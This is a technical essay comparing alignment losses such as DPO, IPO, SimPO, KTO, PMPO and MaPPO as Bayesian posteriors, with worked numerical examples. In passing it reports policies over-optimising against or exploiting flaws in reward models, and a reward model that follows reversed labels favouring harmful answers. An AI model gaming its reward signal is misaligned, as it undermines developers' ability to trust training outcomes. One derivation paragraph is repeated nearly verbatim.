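At τ = 0.1, every recorded choice sets a target of 5 for the gap between two log-ratios, in favour of the winner. C beats A in 71% of their comparisons, so the targets for that pair average 2.14 in favour of C. They average 1.00 for B over A and 1.25 for C over B. No policy can produce all three average gaps, because the gap for C over A must equal the sum of the other two, which is 2.25. The least-squares fit gives gaps of 2.18, 0.96 and 1.21, exactly matching the win-rate formula.

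The IPO loss is a squared error, which is the negative log-likelihood of a measurement with Gaussian noise. A recorded choice has only two possible values, so the loss cannot be read exactly as a likelihood of the annotators' choices. Its optimum has the form of a posterior, with exp(w/τ) as the evidence, where w is a response's win rate and τ is the regularization strength. This evidence depends on the opponents as well as the annotator. If stronger responses join the comparisons, the win rates of responses A, B and C all fall and the differences between them change, even though nobody's opinion of the three responses has changed.

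Azar and colleagues also report a four-response example at τ = 0.1 in which IPO favours a response that beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favours one that wins 99% of the time against one rival but only 25% of the time against the other two. DPO's choice can't be its population optimum if all pairs are equally common, because a Bradley-Terry fit to such data matches each response's total number of wins and so gives the highest strength to the response with the most wins. Sampling or incomplete training may explain the reported result.

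### SimPO and the flat prior

*SimPO* (2024) drops the reference model and uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward, so that the training reward matches the probabilities the model uses to generate text. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ ),

where |y| is the length in tokens and γ is a target margin.

Without length normalisation and the margin, this loss has an exact Bayesian interpretation. Çağatan and Akgün derive it from an objective that adds β times the policy's entropy to the average reward. Entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so the optimum is a posterior with a uniform prior, π ∝ exp(r/β). In the running example at β = 1, this posterior is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Çağatan and Akgün stress that length normalisation and the margin do not follow from the derivation, and describe them as practical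 additions.

Length normalisation, which counters the Luce rule's bias towards short responses, disturbs the flat prior. At the optimum of the normalised loss without a margin, (β/|y|) log π(y) equals r(y) plus a constant c, so

π(y) = exp(c|y|/β) exp(r(y)|y|/β).

In the factor exp(c|y|/β), c has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so it depends on every reward. A prior cannot depend on the evidence, so this factor is not a prior over lengths, although it looks like one. If β is 10 and all three responses in the example have ten tokens, the policy is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). If C has twenty tokens instead, the policy becomes (0.25, 0.37, 0.38), although the annotator's choices are the same.

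The formula also counts the evidence |y|/β times. *SimPO* notes that a large β, such as 10, works better in some settings. In DPO, a β of 10 would pull the model extremely strongly towards the reference model, but in SimPO it means the evidence for a 200-token response counts 20 times, as it would at β = 0.05 without length normalisation.

### What a target margin means

A margin can be part of a genuine likelihood if annotators are allowed to declare ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use the Rao-Kupper model, in which an annotator reports a preference only when the perceived difference passes a threshold α:

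P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂ − α).

The remaining probability is that of a tie. With α = log 3, equally good responses tie half the time. In the running example, C beats A in 45% of comparisons, A beats C in 12%, and they tie in 43%. Chen and colleagues point out that DPO with a fixed offset is this model's loss for pairs with a clear winner. SimPO's γ appears in the same place in the formula as that offset.

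However, most preference datasets contain no ties, even though the two win probabilities add up to less than 1. Under the Rao-Kupper model, a long series of comparisons without a tie would be strong evidence that the responses differ greatly. Fitting a loss with a margin therefore inflates the estimated difference, even if the annotators had no option to declare a tie. If an annotator must choose and picks C over A 71% of the time, a loss with γ = log 3 is minimized for this pair alone when C is 5 times as strong as A, instead of the true 2.5. The margin doesn't change the estimate for an evenly split pair, so it exaggerates existing preferences without creating new ones. In a likelihood for forced choices, the two probabilities must sum to 1, so SimPO's full loss has no exact Bayesian interpretation for ordinary preference data.

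Recorded ties are useful evidence too. Chen and colleagues added near-ties to translation and summarisation datasets. Ordinary DPO had to treat the slightly better response as the winner, and its performance fell. The policy stayed closer to the reference model, as the DPO optimum does when annotators are evenly divided. Two versions of DPO that assign a probability to ties also stayed closer to the reference model, without the loss in performance.

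In one translation test at β = 0.1, a DPO model trained only on clear preferences correctly classified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new near-ties. The Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 75% and 72%, respectively. Chen and colleagues defined near-ties by an automatic quality score, so the results don't show how often people would declare a tie.

### Ranking with a hinge

Other losses without a reference model do not even start from a choice probability. For SLiC-HF, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* gives the loss

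max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y*),

where y* is a high-quality example or the top-ranked candidate. The hinge, max(0, ·), stops pushing once the chosen response is ahead by δ in log-probability.

If C beats A in 71% of comparisons, the expected hinge loss is lowest when C leads by exactly δ, and the same is true at 51% or 99%. The minimum depends only on which response wins more often, so the hinge loss discards the frequencies that a Bradley-Terry fit uses to estimate strengths. The imitation term, −λ log π(y*), keeps the policy near good text and in practice partly serves as a prior. But exp(−loss) is not a probability distribution over the two possible choices, so there is no exact likelihood here either.

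### KTO and single labels

Preference pairs are not always available, since a user may only approve or reject a single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on such labels with a loss based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains.

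In KTO, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) takes the place of money. Let

s(y) = σ( β [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − z₀] ),

where z₀ is the reference point. The loss is λ_D(1 − s(y)) for a desirable response and λ_U s(y) for an undesirable one, with weights λ_D and λ_U. This is the same as subtracting the response's value from its weight, the form in which *MR-Align* (2025) presents KTO before adapting it to make reasoning models more factual. The reference point is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. According to *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies the idea to image generators, it is an average over all prompts in the dataset.

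A standard likelihood for binary labels would treat s(y) as the probability of approval and charge −log s(y) for a desirable response and −log(1 − s(y)) for an undesirable one. The reference point even has a sensible meaning in such a model. If the policy is the posterior over responses for a reward r, and z₀ is its KL divergence for that prompt, then

β [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − z₀] = r(y) − (average reward under π).

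Approval would therefore mean that a response seems better than the policy's average output. For the policy (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) at β = 1, annotators would approve A 42% of the time, B 52% and C 65%. With labels at these rates, this posterior would minimize the logarithmic loss. However, annotators would have to grade responses against the output of a policy that does not exist until training has finished.

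KTO leaves out the logarithm, which changes what the loss rewards. If annotators approve a response with probability q and both weights are 1, the expected loss is

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s.

With the reference point held fixed, this is linear in s, with its minimum at s = 1 when q is above one half and at s = 0 when q is below. Annotators approve of A only 42% of the time, so training pushes its probability towards zero instead of stopping at 42%. If λ_U were 2.25 times λ_D, in line with the median loss aversion, the threshold would rise to 69%, and none of the three responses would exceed it. KTO has no exact Bayesian interpretation, because its loss is not the negative logarithm of any probability for the labels.

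Leaving out the logarithm can still be useful. Suppose someone mislabels a terrible answer as desirable, and the policy has s = 0.01 for it. Before multiplying by β, the logarithmic loss gives this example a weight of 0.99, close to the maximum, while KTO gives it 0.01. KTO therefore gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the policy, even when the label is correct and the policy is badly wrong.

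Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO partly on preference data, labeling the winner of each pair desirable and the loser undesirable. In the running example, if pairs of different responses are drawn uniformly, A wins 34% of its comparisons, B 49% and C 67%. With equal weights and unlimited training, KTO would put all the probability on C at any β. Real training stops earlier, and the gradient shrinks as s approaches 0 or 1.

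Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and could match it with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. They also tried an even simpler method, an offline version of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO for every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. A method can evidently perform well without a plausible model of how annotators choose, so good benchmark results are weak evidence that DPO's preference model is right.

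### PMPO: learning from success and failure

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, also use single labels, but they start from Bayes' rule. Let S be the event that a response succeeds. Their method, PMPO, raises log P(S) by expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between inferring something hidden and refitting a model to it. For any distribution q over responses,

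log P(S) = Σ q(y) log[π(y)P(S|y)/q(y)] + KL(q, π(·|S)),

where π(·|S) is the policy conditioned on success.

The expectation step sets π to the reference model and chooses q to make the KL divergence zero. By Bayes' rule, this gives

q(y) = π_ref(y) P(S|y) / Z,

where Z is the reference model's success rate. The maximisation step holds q fixed and changes π. Only Σ q(y) log π(y) depends on π, and it equals

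Σ π_ref(y) [P(S|y)/Z] log π(y).

This objective is ordinary imitation of the reference model's responses, with each response weighted by its chance of success. If the labels only record success or failure, the developer trains only on the successes. In the running example, with success probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, imitating the successes leads to the usual posterior over responses, (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). The objective doesn't need a KL penalty because the samples already come from the reference model.

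To learn from failures, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace P(S|y) with one minus the probability of failure. Let Z′ be the reference model's failure rate and t the distribution of its failed responses. Apart from constants, the maximisation step becomes

−Σ t(y) log π(y) − (1/Z′) KL(π_ref, π).

The policy moves away from the failures while the KL term preserves everything else. In the example, Z′ is 0.74, the KL weight is 1.35, and the optimum is again (0.46, 0.35, 0.19).

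PMPO simplifies this by using the same KL weight β for every prompt, which makes the optimum proportional to βπ_ref − t. At β = 2, this gives (0.55, 0.32, 0.13), a smaller change than the posterior gives. If β is below about 1.08, βπ_ref − t is negative for A, and the objective grows without limit as A's probability approaches zero. This fits the experiments on simulated control tasks, where training on failures alone required β above 1, while training on successes alone worked about equally well at every β tested, including zero.

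When both kinds of example are available, PMPO adds the two objectives with weights α and 1 − α, so the exact KL weight is (1 − α)/Z′. In the main language experiment, a two-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model labelled the best two as successes. This labelling makes half the responses failures, so the exact KL weight is 1 when α = 0.5. With the researchers' default KL weight of 0.5, the optimum moves twice as far from the reference model as the posterior does, and it eliminates any response with less than a 25% chance of success.

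These success labels also depend on the other three responses, so a response may fail later in training only because its competitors have improved. Training also refreshes the reference model, which applies the evidence again. The Bayesian reading is exact for one update with the right KL weight but does not describe the final policy.

Failures can be very informative. In a robot-stacking test, imitating all the recorded episodes earned an average reward of 24, and imitating only the successful actions earned 27. Imitating all episodes while also learning from the failures earned 77, and combining all three earned 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make this effect large. In the language experiment, the model trained on both positive and negative labels learned fastest, but it also exploited flaws in the reward model soonest, and its win rate against the original model eventually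 dropped.

### Sets of responses

Developers who generate several responses per prompt can also extend the Luce rule from pairs to sets. In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) imagine an annotator who picks one response from the whole pool, and use the DPO ratio (π/π_ref)^β as each response's strength. The probability that the pick comes from the accepted set is the total strength of the accepted responses divided by the total strength of the pool. Their loss, MPO, is the negative logarithm of this probability. If A is rejected and B and C are accepted, the annotator in the running example would pick from the accepted set with probability 0.8.

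This likelihood would be valid if someone made such a pick, but nobody does. In the weighted version of the method, a response is accepted if its reward-model score is above the average for the prompt. The loss also depends only on the total strength of the accepted set, so raising C alone can reduce it as much as raising both B and C, even if B falls. The developer wanted to record that both responses were good, but the likelihood requires only one of them to be good.

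Gupta and colleagues contrast MPO with InfoNCA, which uses the scores themselves. For a score S(y) and a temperature T, InfoNCA fits the shares of (π/π_ref)^β within the set to shares proportional to exp(S/T). If the sets cover all responses, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(S(y)/(βT)).

This is an exact posterior over responses with the score as the reward, and it counts the evidence 1/(βT) times.

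### Two ways to approximate one posterior

RLHF and PMPO can have the same target posterior π* and still produce different policies, because RLHF minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π, π*), while PMPO's maximisation step minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(π*, π). The direction matters only if the policy cannot represent π* or is not trained to its optimum.

Suppose a reply has an opening and a body, each either formal or casual. Under the posterior, both parts are formal with probability 0.6 and both are casual with probability 0.4, so the styles never mix. Suppose also that the policy can only choose the style of each part independently.

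Forward KL requires the policy to cover everything the posterior produces. The best-fitting policy independently makes each part formal 60% of the time, so 48% of its replies mix the two styles, which the posterior never does. Reverse KL is infinite if the policy ever produces a mixed reply, so the best-fitting policy always writes formally and omits the casual replies that make up 40% of the posterior. Which error is worse depends on the use. A medical assistant might do better to miss some good answers than to produce incoherent ones, but this might not be true of a brainstorming tool.

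A real language model generates each token based on the earlier ones, so it could easily represent this posterior. But it may lack the capacity to match a complicated posterior for every prompt, in which case the two directions would lead to different approximations.

Forward and reverse KL also need different samples. Forward KL can reuse responses from the reference model, weighted by exp(r/β). At β = 0.1, almost all the weight in the running example falls on C, so nine out of ten samples contribute almost nothing. Reverse KL uses samples from the current policy, which produces C more often as training proceeds. But if the policy has stopped producing some kind of response, these samples will not show that it is missing.

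Reversing the penalty against the reference model, by contrast, changes the target. If the objective is average reward minus β KL(π_ref, π), the optimum is

π(y) = π_ref(y) β/(c − r(y)),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 1, the running example gives (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) instead of (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). The factor that multiplies the prior contains c, which depends on the rewards of all the responses. Changing the reward of B would therefore change the odds between A and C. Under Bayes' rule, those odds depend only on the priors and likelihoods of A and C, so this objective has no exact Bayesian reading with π_ref as the prior.

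### Controlled comparisons

Few experiments vary only the prior or only the evidence. Çağatan and Akgün come close, because their summarisation runs with and without a KL penalty used the same optimiser and differed in whether the reward included the reference model. At a learning rate of 10^(−6), the runs without the penalty, which correspond to a flat prior, over-optimised at all three model sizes. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably at that rate with the penalty, and at a tenth of that rate without it. The entropy bonus grew in the runs that over-optimised and shrank in the stable ones, so high entropy did not indicate that a run was safe from over-optimisation.

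SimPO has the same flat prior in its simplest form, yet it performs well on fixed datasets. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and the target margin partly replace the missing reference model. They did not test this directly, and they dropped a second dataset because they could not reproduce the DPO baseline on it.

A 2025 revision of the MPO paper reports a length-controlled win rate up to 17.5% better than the strongest baseline on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to instructions. Gupta and colleagues compared MPO with DPO, SimPO, InfoNCA and other methods after training on UltraFeedback. MPO uses more responses per prompt than pairwise methods do, so its advantage over DPO may come from the extra data rather than from a better account of preferences. The comparison with InfoNCA is more informative because both methods use whole sets of responses,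 but the researchers were testing their own method.

In the table, r is the Bradley-Terry reward and w the expected win rate.

| Objective | Assumed data | Prior | Evidence | Population optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs, Bradley-Terry choices | π_ref | exp(r/β), unbounded | ∝ π_ref exp(r/β) |
| IPO | Pairs from a known comparison distribution | π_ref | exp(w/τ), bounded | ∝ π_ref exp(w/τ) |
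| SimPO without lengths or margin | Pairs, Bradley-Terry choices | Uniform | exp(r/β) | ∝ exp(r/β) |
| SimPO in full | Pairs | None independent of the data | Reward scaled by length, exaggerated by the margin | No general formula |
| SLiC-HF | Pairs and good examples | None; imitation partly replaces it | Which response wins more often | No posterior |
| KTO | Single responses, good or bad | No exact prior; π_ref sets the baseline | Whether approval passes a threshold | No posterior; pushes towards extremes |
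| PMPO, one exact update | Single responses, success or failure | π_ref | P(S given y) | ∝ π_ref P(S given y) |
| MPO | Accepted and rejected sets | π_ref | An imagined pick from the accepted set | No finite optimum if the sets never vary |
| InfoNCA | Sets with numerical scores | π_ref | exp(S/(βT)) | ∝ π_ref exp(S/(βT)) |

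## Limited data and priors over policies

The population optima of DPO and related methods describe training on unlimited comparisons, but real datasets are finite, and many hold only one judgement of each pair. With so few observations, a statistician would put a prior on the unknown reward function or policy. DPO's reference model enters the loss differently from such a prior, despite resembling one, and gives no protection when data are scarce.

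### The reference model as an offset

Azar and colleagues write the DPO loss for one pair in a form that separates the two models:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

The π_ref term stays fixed during training. In logistic regression, statisticians call such a term an offset, a known number that shifts the prediction. For C against A at β = 1, the offset is −log(0.1/0.6), or 1.79. Training adjusts the policy's log-odds until they match the log-odds of the annotator's choices after 1.79 is added. DPO training is maximum likelihood, so it uses no prior over rewards or policies.

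An offset and a prior respond differently to the amount of data. At β = 1, DPO multiplies the reference odds of C against A by 2.5 whether C wins five of seven comparisons with A or 500 of 700. With a standard normal prior on the reward gap between C and A, the most probable gap is 0.55 after five wins in seven and 0.91 after 500 in 700, when it is close to the 0.92 that the frequencies alone imply. The offset keeps its full effect however many comparisons there are, and it doesn't shrink the estimated gap toward zero when there are only seven.

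### Unanimous choices

The lack of a prior is most harmful when one response wins every recorded comparison, as C did in its three comparisons with A in the earlier example. The fitted reward gap is then infinite, and Azar and colleagues show that the losing response gets zero probability at every β.

This can happen even when annotators disagree, because a small sample of comparisons may still be unanimous. In an example from Azar and colleagues, the true preference for the better response is 80%. With three comparisons, that response wins all of them 51% of the time. With one comparison per pair, every pair is unanimous. A network shares its parameters across prompts, so similar pairs with opposite labels limit each other's effect, and real training doesn't drive the probability of every rejected response to zero. This limit comes from the network and the mix of data, not from β.

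Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF overfits less than DPO because its separate reward model underfits. Developers regularise that model, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Besides IPO, whose bounded evidence keeps the optimum finite, Azar and colleagues mention stopping training early. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that early stopping is hard to do well, because the checkpoint with the best validation loss did not give the best responses.

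A prior on the gap solves the problem directly. Let d be the reward gap between winner and loser, with a standard normal prior. After n wins and no losses, the logarithm of the posterior density is

n log σ(d) − d²/2 + constant.

Suppose one response wins all n comparisons with another, and the difference d between their rewards has a standard normal prior. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log posterior is n log σ(d) − d²/2, up to a constant, where σ is the logistic function. Setting its slope to zero gives d = n/(1 + e^d), which has one finite solution for every n. If β is the weight on the KL penalty, the optimal policy's odds of producing the winning response rather than the other are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(d/β).

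| Wins in a row | Most probable gap | Change in odds at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | × 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.88 | × 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.63 | × 26 |
| 100 | 3.36 | × 830 |

DPO's optimum would be infinite in every row. With the prior, three straight wins for C over A move the odds of C against A from 1:6 under the reference policy to nearly even.

Because the prior centres on a gap of zero, the policy equals the reference model before any data arrive. The reference model is therefore the centre of a genuine prior over policies, and the variance of the normal distribution, not β, determines how quickly comparisons move the policy away from it. A developer could implement this by adding the penalty d²/2 once for each pair of responses, however many times annotators compare them. Adding it once per comparison would make the total penalty grow with the data, so its influence would never fade.

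### Is DPO a maximum a posteriori estimate?

The gaps in the table are maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimates, the peaks of a posterior. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* that DPO itself yields a MAP estimate. They train a large model on a smaller model's successes and failures in tasks such as simulated shopping, and use the claim to analyse why this works. In an appendix, they give policies a prior proportional to exp(−β KL(π, π_ref)), multiply it by the Bradley-Terry likelihood, and state that minimising the negative log-posterior gives the DPO loss.

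The multiplication actually gives

−Σ log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ) + β KL(π, π_ref),

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs. The sum is the DPO loss, but the KL term is not part of it. Rafailov and colleagues had already used up their KL penalty in deriving the implicit reward. The prior proposed by Ye and colleagues brings in the reference model again, on top of the offset.

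The loss that Ye and colleagues give for their own method does include an extra β KL term, so the claim fits it better, though not exactly, because their loss averages over pairs while the log-posterior sums over them. With N pairs, an average loss plus β KL corresponds to the prior exp(−Nβ KL), which becomes stronger as the dataset grows.

The difference matters when the choices are unanimous. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses to a prompt, β = 1, and one response wins every comparison. DPO moves that response's probability towards 1. Minimizing the averaged loss with the KL term gives 0.78, regardless of the number of wins. The true posterior for the stated prior peaks at 0.78 after one win and at 0.99995 after ten. The posterior moves this quickly because the KL divergence from an even split can't exceed log 2, so a policy that always gives one response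 still has half the prior density of the reference model. Under the normal prior on the gap, ten wins raise the probability only to 0.84.

Compared with supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, preference training raised a 70-billion-parameter model's average score from 65.1 to 65.9 in the shopping task and by two to three points in two other environments. These results support learning from a weaker model's failures, but they don't test the prior.

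### What a full posterior adds

A MAP estimate is still a single number, so it does not show how uncertain the gap is. After one win, the posterior for the gap peaks at 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.91, and there is a 33% chance that the losing response is better. After ten wins, the peak rises to 1.63 and that chance falls to about 0.2%.

There is more than one way to turn such a posterior into a policy, and the results can be completely different. Suppose the reward of a response is uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean m and variance s². The posterior over responses weights the reference probability by exp(r/β), so a natural step is to average this weight over the possible values of r. The exponent inside the average is

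r/β − (r − m)²/(2s²) = −(r − m − s²/β)²/(2s²) + m/β + s²/(2β²).

The squared term containing r is a normal density with a shifted mean, and it integrates to the same constant as before. What remains is

average of exp(r/β) = exp( m/β + s²/(2β²) ).

Uncertainty therefore adds s²/(2β²) to the logarithm of the weight. If two responses have the same mean reward, the one whose reward is more uncertain becomes more probable. This happens because the weight is exponential in the reward, so a chance of a very high reward raises the average weight more than an equal chance of a very low reward reduces it.

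Maximising expected reward with a KL penalty has no such bias. The objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior replaces r with its posterior mean m. The optimum is then π_ref exp(m/β), normalised, which does not depend on the posterior variance.

Suppose two responses have equal reference probability. Annotators have compared one many times, and its reward has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The other is nearly untested, and its reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging the weights exp(r/β) over this uncertainty, assuming normally distributed rewards, gives the two responses almost equal probability at β = 1. The untested response gets 73% of the probability at β = 0.5 and practically all of it at β = 0.1. A policy that uses only the mean rewards gives the tested response 99% at β = 0.1.

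Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, makes the same distinction with a choice between two actions that each give a reward of 1 or 0. If an action's reward is 1 with probability p, control as inference weights the action by pe + (1 − p), the average of the exponentiated reward, whereas Tolpin's method weights it by e^p, the exponential of the average reward. The reward here is random, but the algebra is the same for a fixed, unknown reward.

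A developer can also draw one reward function from the posterior and follow the policy that is optimal for it. Over many draws at β = 0.1, this produces the tested response about 69% of the time, roughly the probability that it is the better of the two. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses posterior sampling for a system that keeps learning after deployment. Its fully Bayesian procedure multiplies an uninformative prior over the reward parameters by the likelihood of a stored set of noisy preferences, then uses the result as the prior for online learning. Trying uncertain responses is sensible here because the system receives feedback and can correct its mistakes, unlike a model trained once on a fixed dataset.

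Tolpin also computes a distribution over policies, but not from preference data. The log-density of a policy is its expected return, and the scale of the rewards determines how widely the distribution spreads. Calling this spread "preference uncertainty" is therefore a modelling choice, much like the choice of β, and no set of comparisons would narrow the spread.

Drawing a whole policy also differs from drawing each action separately. In one of Tolpin's examples, one action earns 1 and ends the episode, while the other earns nothing and may lead back to the same choice. The distribution over policies selects the second action 27% of the time, regardless of the chance of returning to the choice. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus selects it 78% of the time if that chance is 90%, because each extra visit adds another bonus. The two methods agree for a single response to a single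 prompt.

### Caution in Bayesian reward models

Posterior means provide some caution. A developer who picks the highest of many maximum-likelihood estimates will tend to pick one that is too high by luck. Posterior means shrink poorly supported estimates towards the prior, and if the prior and the likelihood are right, picking the highest one introduces no bias. Avoiding a response merely because its reward is uncertain requires a utility function that counts possible losses more heavily than equal gains, and neither Bayes' rule nor the preference data supply one.

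Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built an early version of this with neural networks. They trained a reward model using low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed network, and gave those weights a normal prior. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so they used the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution at the posterior's peak and matches its curvature there. For the gap after one win, this would give a standard deviation of 0.90, compared with the exact 0.91. In a network, it gives each response a mean reward and a variance, and the variance should be larger for text unlike the training data.

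They then subtracted either k standard deviations or k times the variance from the mean. The developer chooses k, so this is a Bayesian estimate with caution added afterwards. The variance penalty has the opposite sign to the optimism in the averaged weights, which amounts to a reward bonus of s²/(2β). At β = 0.1, k would have to be 5 just to cancel that bonus.

Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulation, in which a reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for the human and labelled pairs for one with 70 million. They sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and used the small reward model to select the best of n. As n grew, the small model's score for the selected responses kept rising, but the large model's score eventually fell. The uncertainty penalty reduced this over-optimisation, and the variance version perhaps did slightly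 better than the other. The results cover selection among samples, not training. They also measure agreement with another reward model, so they show that the variance identified some of the small model's errors but not that people would prefer the responses.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the prior on the probability z that one response beats another. Their reward model reads several example preferences along with the pair it has to judge. Instead of a single score, it outputs the mean and the concentration of a Beta distribution (a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1). The training loss is

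−E[log z] + λ KL(q, Beta(1, 1)),

where q is the model's distribution, the average E runs over q, and Beta(1, 1) is uniform. At λ = 1 this is ordinary variational inference, and the optimum after one observed win is Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3. That is the exact posterior for a uniform prior and one success. A Bradley-Terry fit would put the probability at 1.

For other values of λ, the best mean is (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ), so one observed win counts as 1/λ wins. Hong and colleagues divide λ by the number of example preferences. With their preferred setting of 0.1 and eight examples, a single win counts as 80, and the best mean is 0.988. The optimum is still finite, as they intended, but the prior does little to moderate it. As they point out, the examples come from other prompts and are not repeated judgements of the same pair. Their weighting is therefore a design choice and does not follow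 from Bayes' rule.

A four-billion-parameter version of the model scored 60.5 on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, when given one example preference and 70.8 when given 64. A conventional Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2 without any examples, so the first model's advantage is its adaptability more than its accuracy. It followed its examples with up to 89% accuracy even when Hong and colleagues reversed the labels to favour harmful or dishonest responses.

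Hong and colleagues used an ablation to isolate the contribution of the prior. They mixed ordinary and reversed examples and measured how far the model's choices departed from the mixture. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model given the same examples and 0.25 for the Beta model without the KL term. Adding the KL term with a fixed weight reduced the error to 0.14, and making the weight depend on the number of examples reduced it to 0.10. Most of the improvement therefore came from the pull towards the prior, with little from the Beta distribution alone.

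Hong and colleagues also used the model as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model in mathematics. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for a Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4% for checking answers exactly. With λ at 0.5, closer to a standard posterior, accuracy was only 50.2%. The reward multiplies the model's utility score by a measure of its confidence, which they call a heuristic. This moves uncertain scores towards zero, lowering positive ones but raising negative ones, so it isn't pessimism in the usual sense.

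### A prior that depends on the labels

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, correctly describe DPO as maximum likelihood and propose a MAP version that needs no posterior variance. A separate reward model scores both responses, and Δ is the difference between the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new loss is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − Δ β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

When Δ is 1, the objective is the same as DPO. In one example, two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem score 0.95 and 0.91, so Δ, the difference between the scores, is 0.04. The push against the rejected solution then has only 4% of its usual weight relative to the push towards the chosen one, which makes sense because the rejected solution is almost as good.

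To obtain this loss from Bayes' rule, Lan and colleagues multiply the likelihood by

(e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) / (e^(r_w) + e^(Δ r_l)),

where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses under the model in training. They call this a prior probability and say that its form keeps it between 0 and 1. But with r_w = 0, r_l = 2 and Δ = 0.04, it equals 4.0. More seriously, the expression treats the two responses differently according to which one won, and a prior has to exist before anyone knows the winner. It also multiplies the likelihood once for every pair, so its influence never fades. The outside reward model certainly contributes information, but it does so through a change to the loss that doesn't correspond to a prior over rewards.

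The change also means that the β log Z terms in the two rewards no longer cancel as they do in DPO. Subtracting only Δ times the second reward leaves (1 − Δ) β log Z, which the MaPPO loss omits. The method also doesn't solve the problem of unanimous choices. For any Δ above zero, the loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whereas a normal prior on the gap would prevent this.

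MaPPO may still be useful. In the arithmetic example, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solution from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. The rejected solution, which was also correct, fell from −43.4 to −443.2 under DPO and to −321.1 under MaPPO. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model had a win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 18.24% after DPO and 30.56% after MaPPO. On Arena-Hard, another automated comparison, its win rate was 14.2% after DPO and 18.4% after MaPPO. These gains may come from the extra reward model, from penalizing rejected responses less, or from both. Neither explanation depends on the Bayesian derivation.

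### Pessimism without a posterior

Barla and colleagues object that DPO and RLHF treat the estimated reward as if it were exact. If one action has a slightly higher estimated reward than another but much greater uncertainty, they consider the safer action more reasonable. Someone who wanted only to maximize expected reward, and who trusted the estimates as posterior means, would still choose the action with the higher estimate. The objection is stronger for maximum-likelihood estimates because they involve no shrinkage.

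The PEPO method splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each, with a slightly reduced margin. To combine the policies, it applies a correction for each prompt, takes the lowest probability that any policy gives each response, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two policies give responses A, B and C probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Without the correction, the minimum is (0.2, 0.3, 0.2), which rescales to (0.29, 0.43, 0.29). B becomes the most probable response because the policies agree about it, although neither ranks it first. PEPO measures uncertainty by how much the result changes from one part of the data to another, without using a prior or posterior.

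The guarantee for PEPO compares its policy with any chosen comparator π*, and the error depends on how well the data cover that comparator:

C* = Σ π*(y)²/π_data(y),

where π_data is the distribution of the compared responses. If the reference model supplies the pairs in the running example and the comparator is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19), C* is 1.12. Guarantees for DPO instead use the largest such value for any policy. Here it is 10, from the policy that always answers C. With real text this worst case can be enormous, because some policies favour responses that hardly ever appear in the data. But the error bound for PEPO also grows with the number of possible responses. Barla and colleagues prove it only for finite tables of prompts and responses, so it says little about how much data a language model needs.

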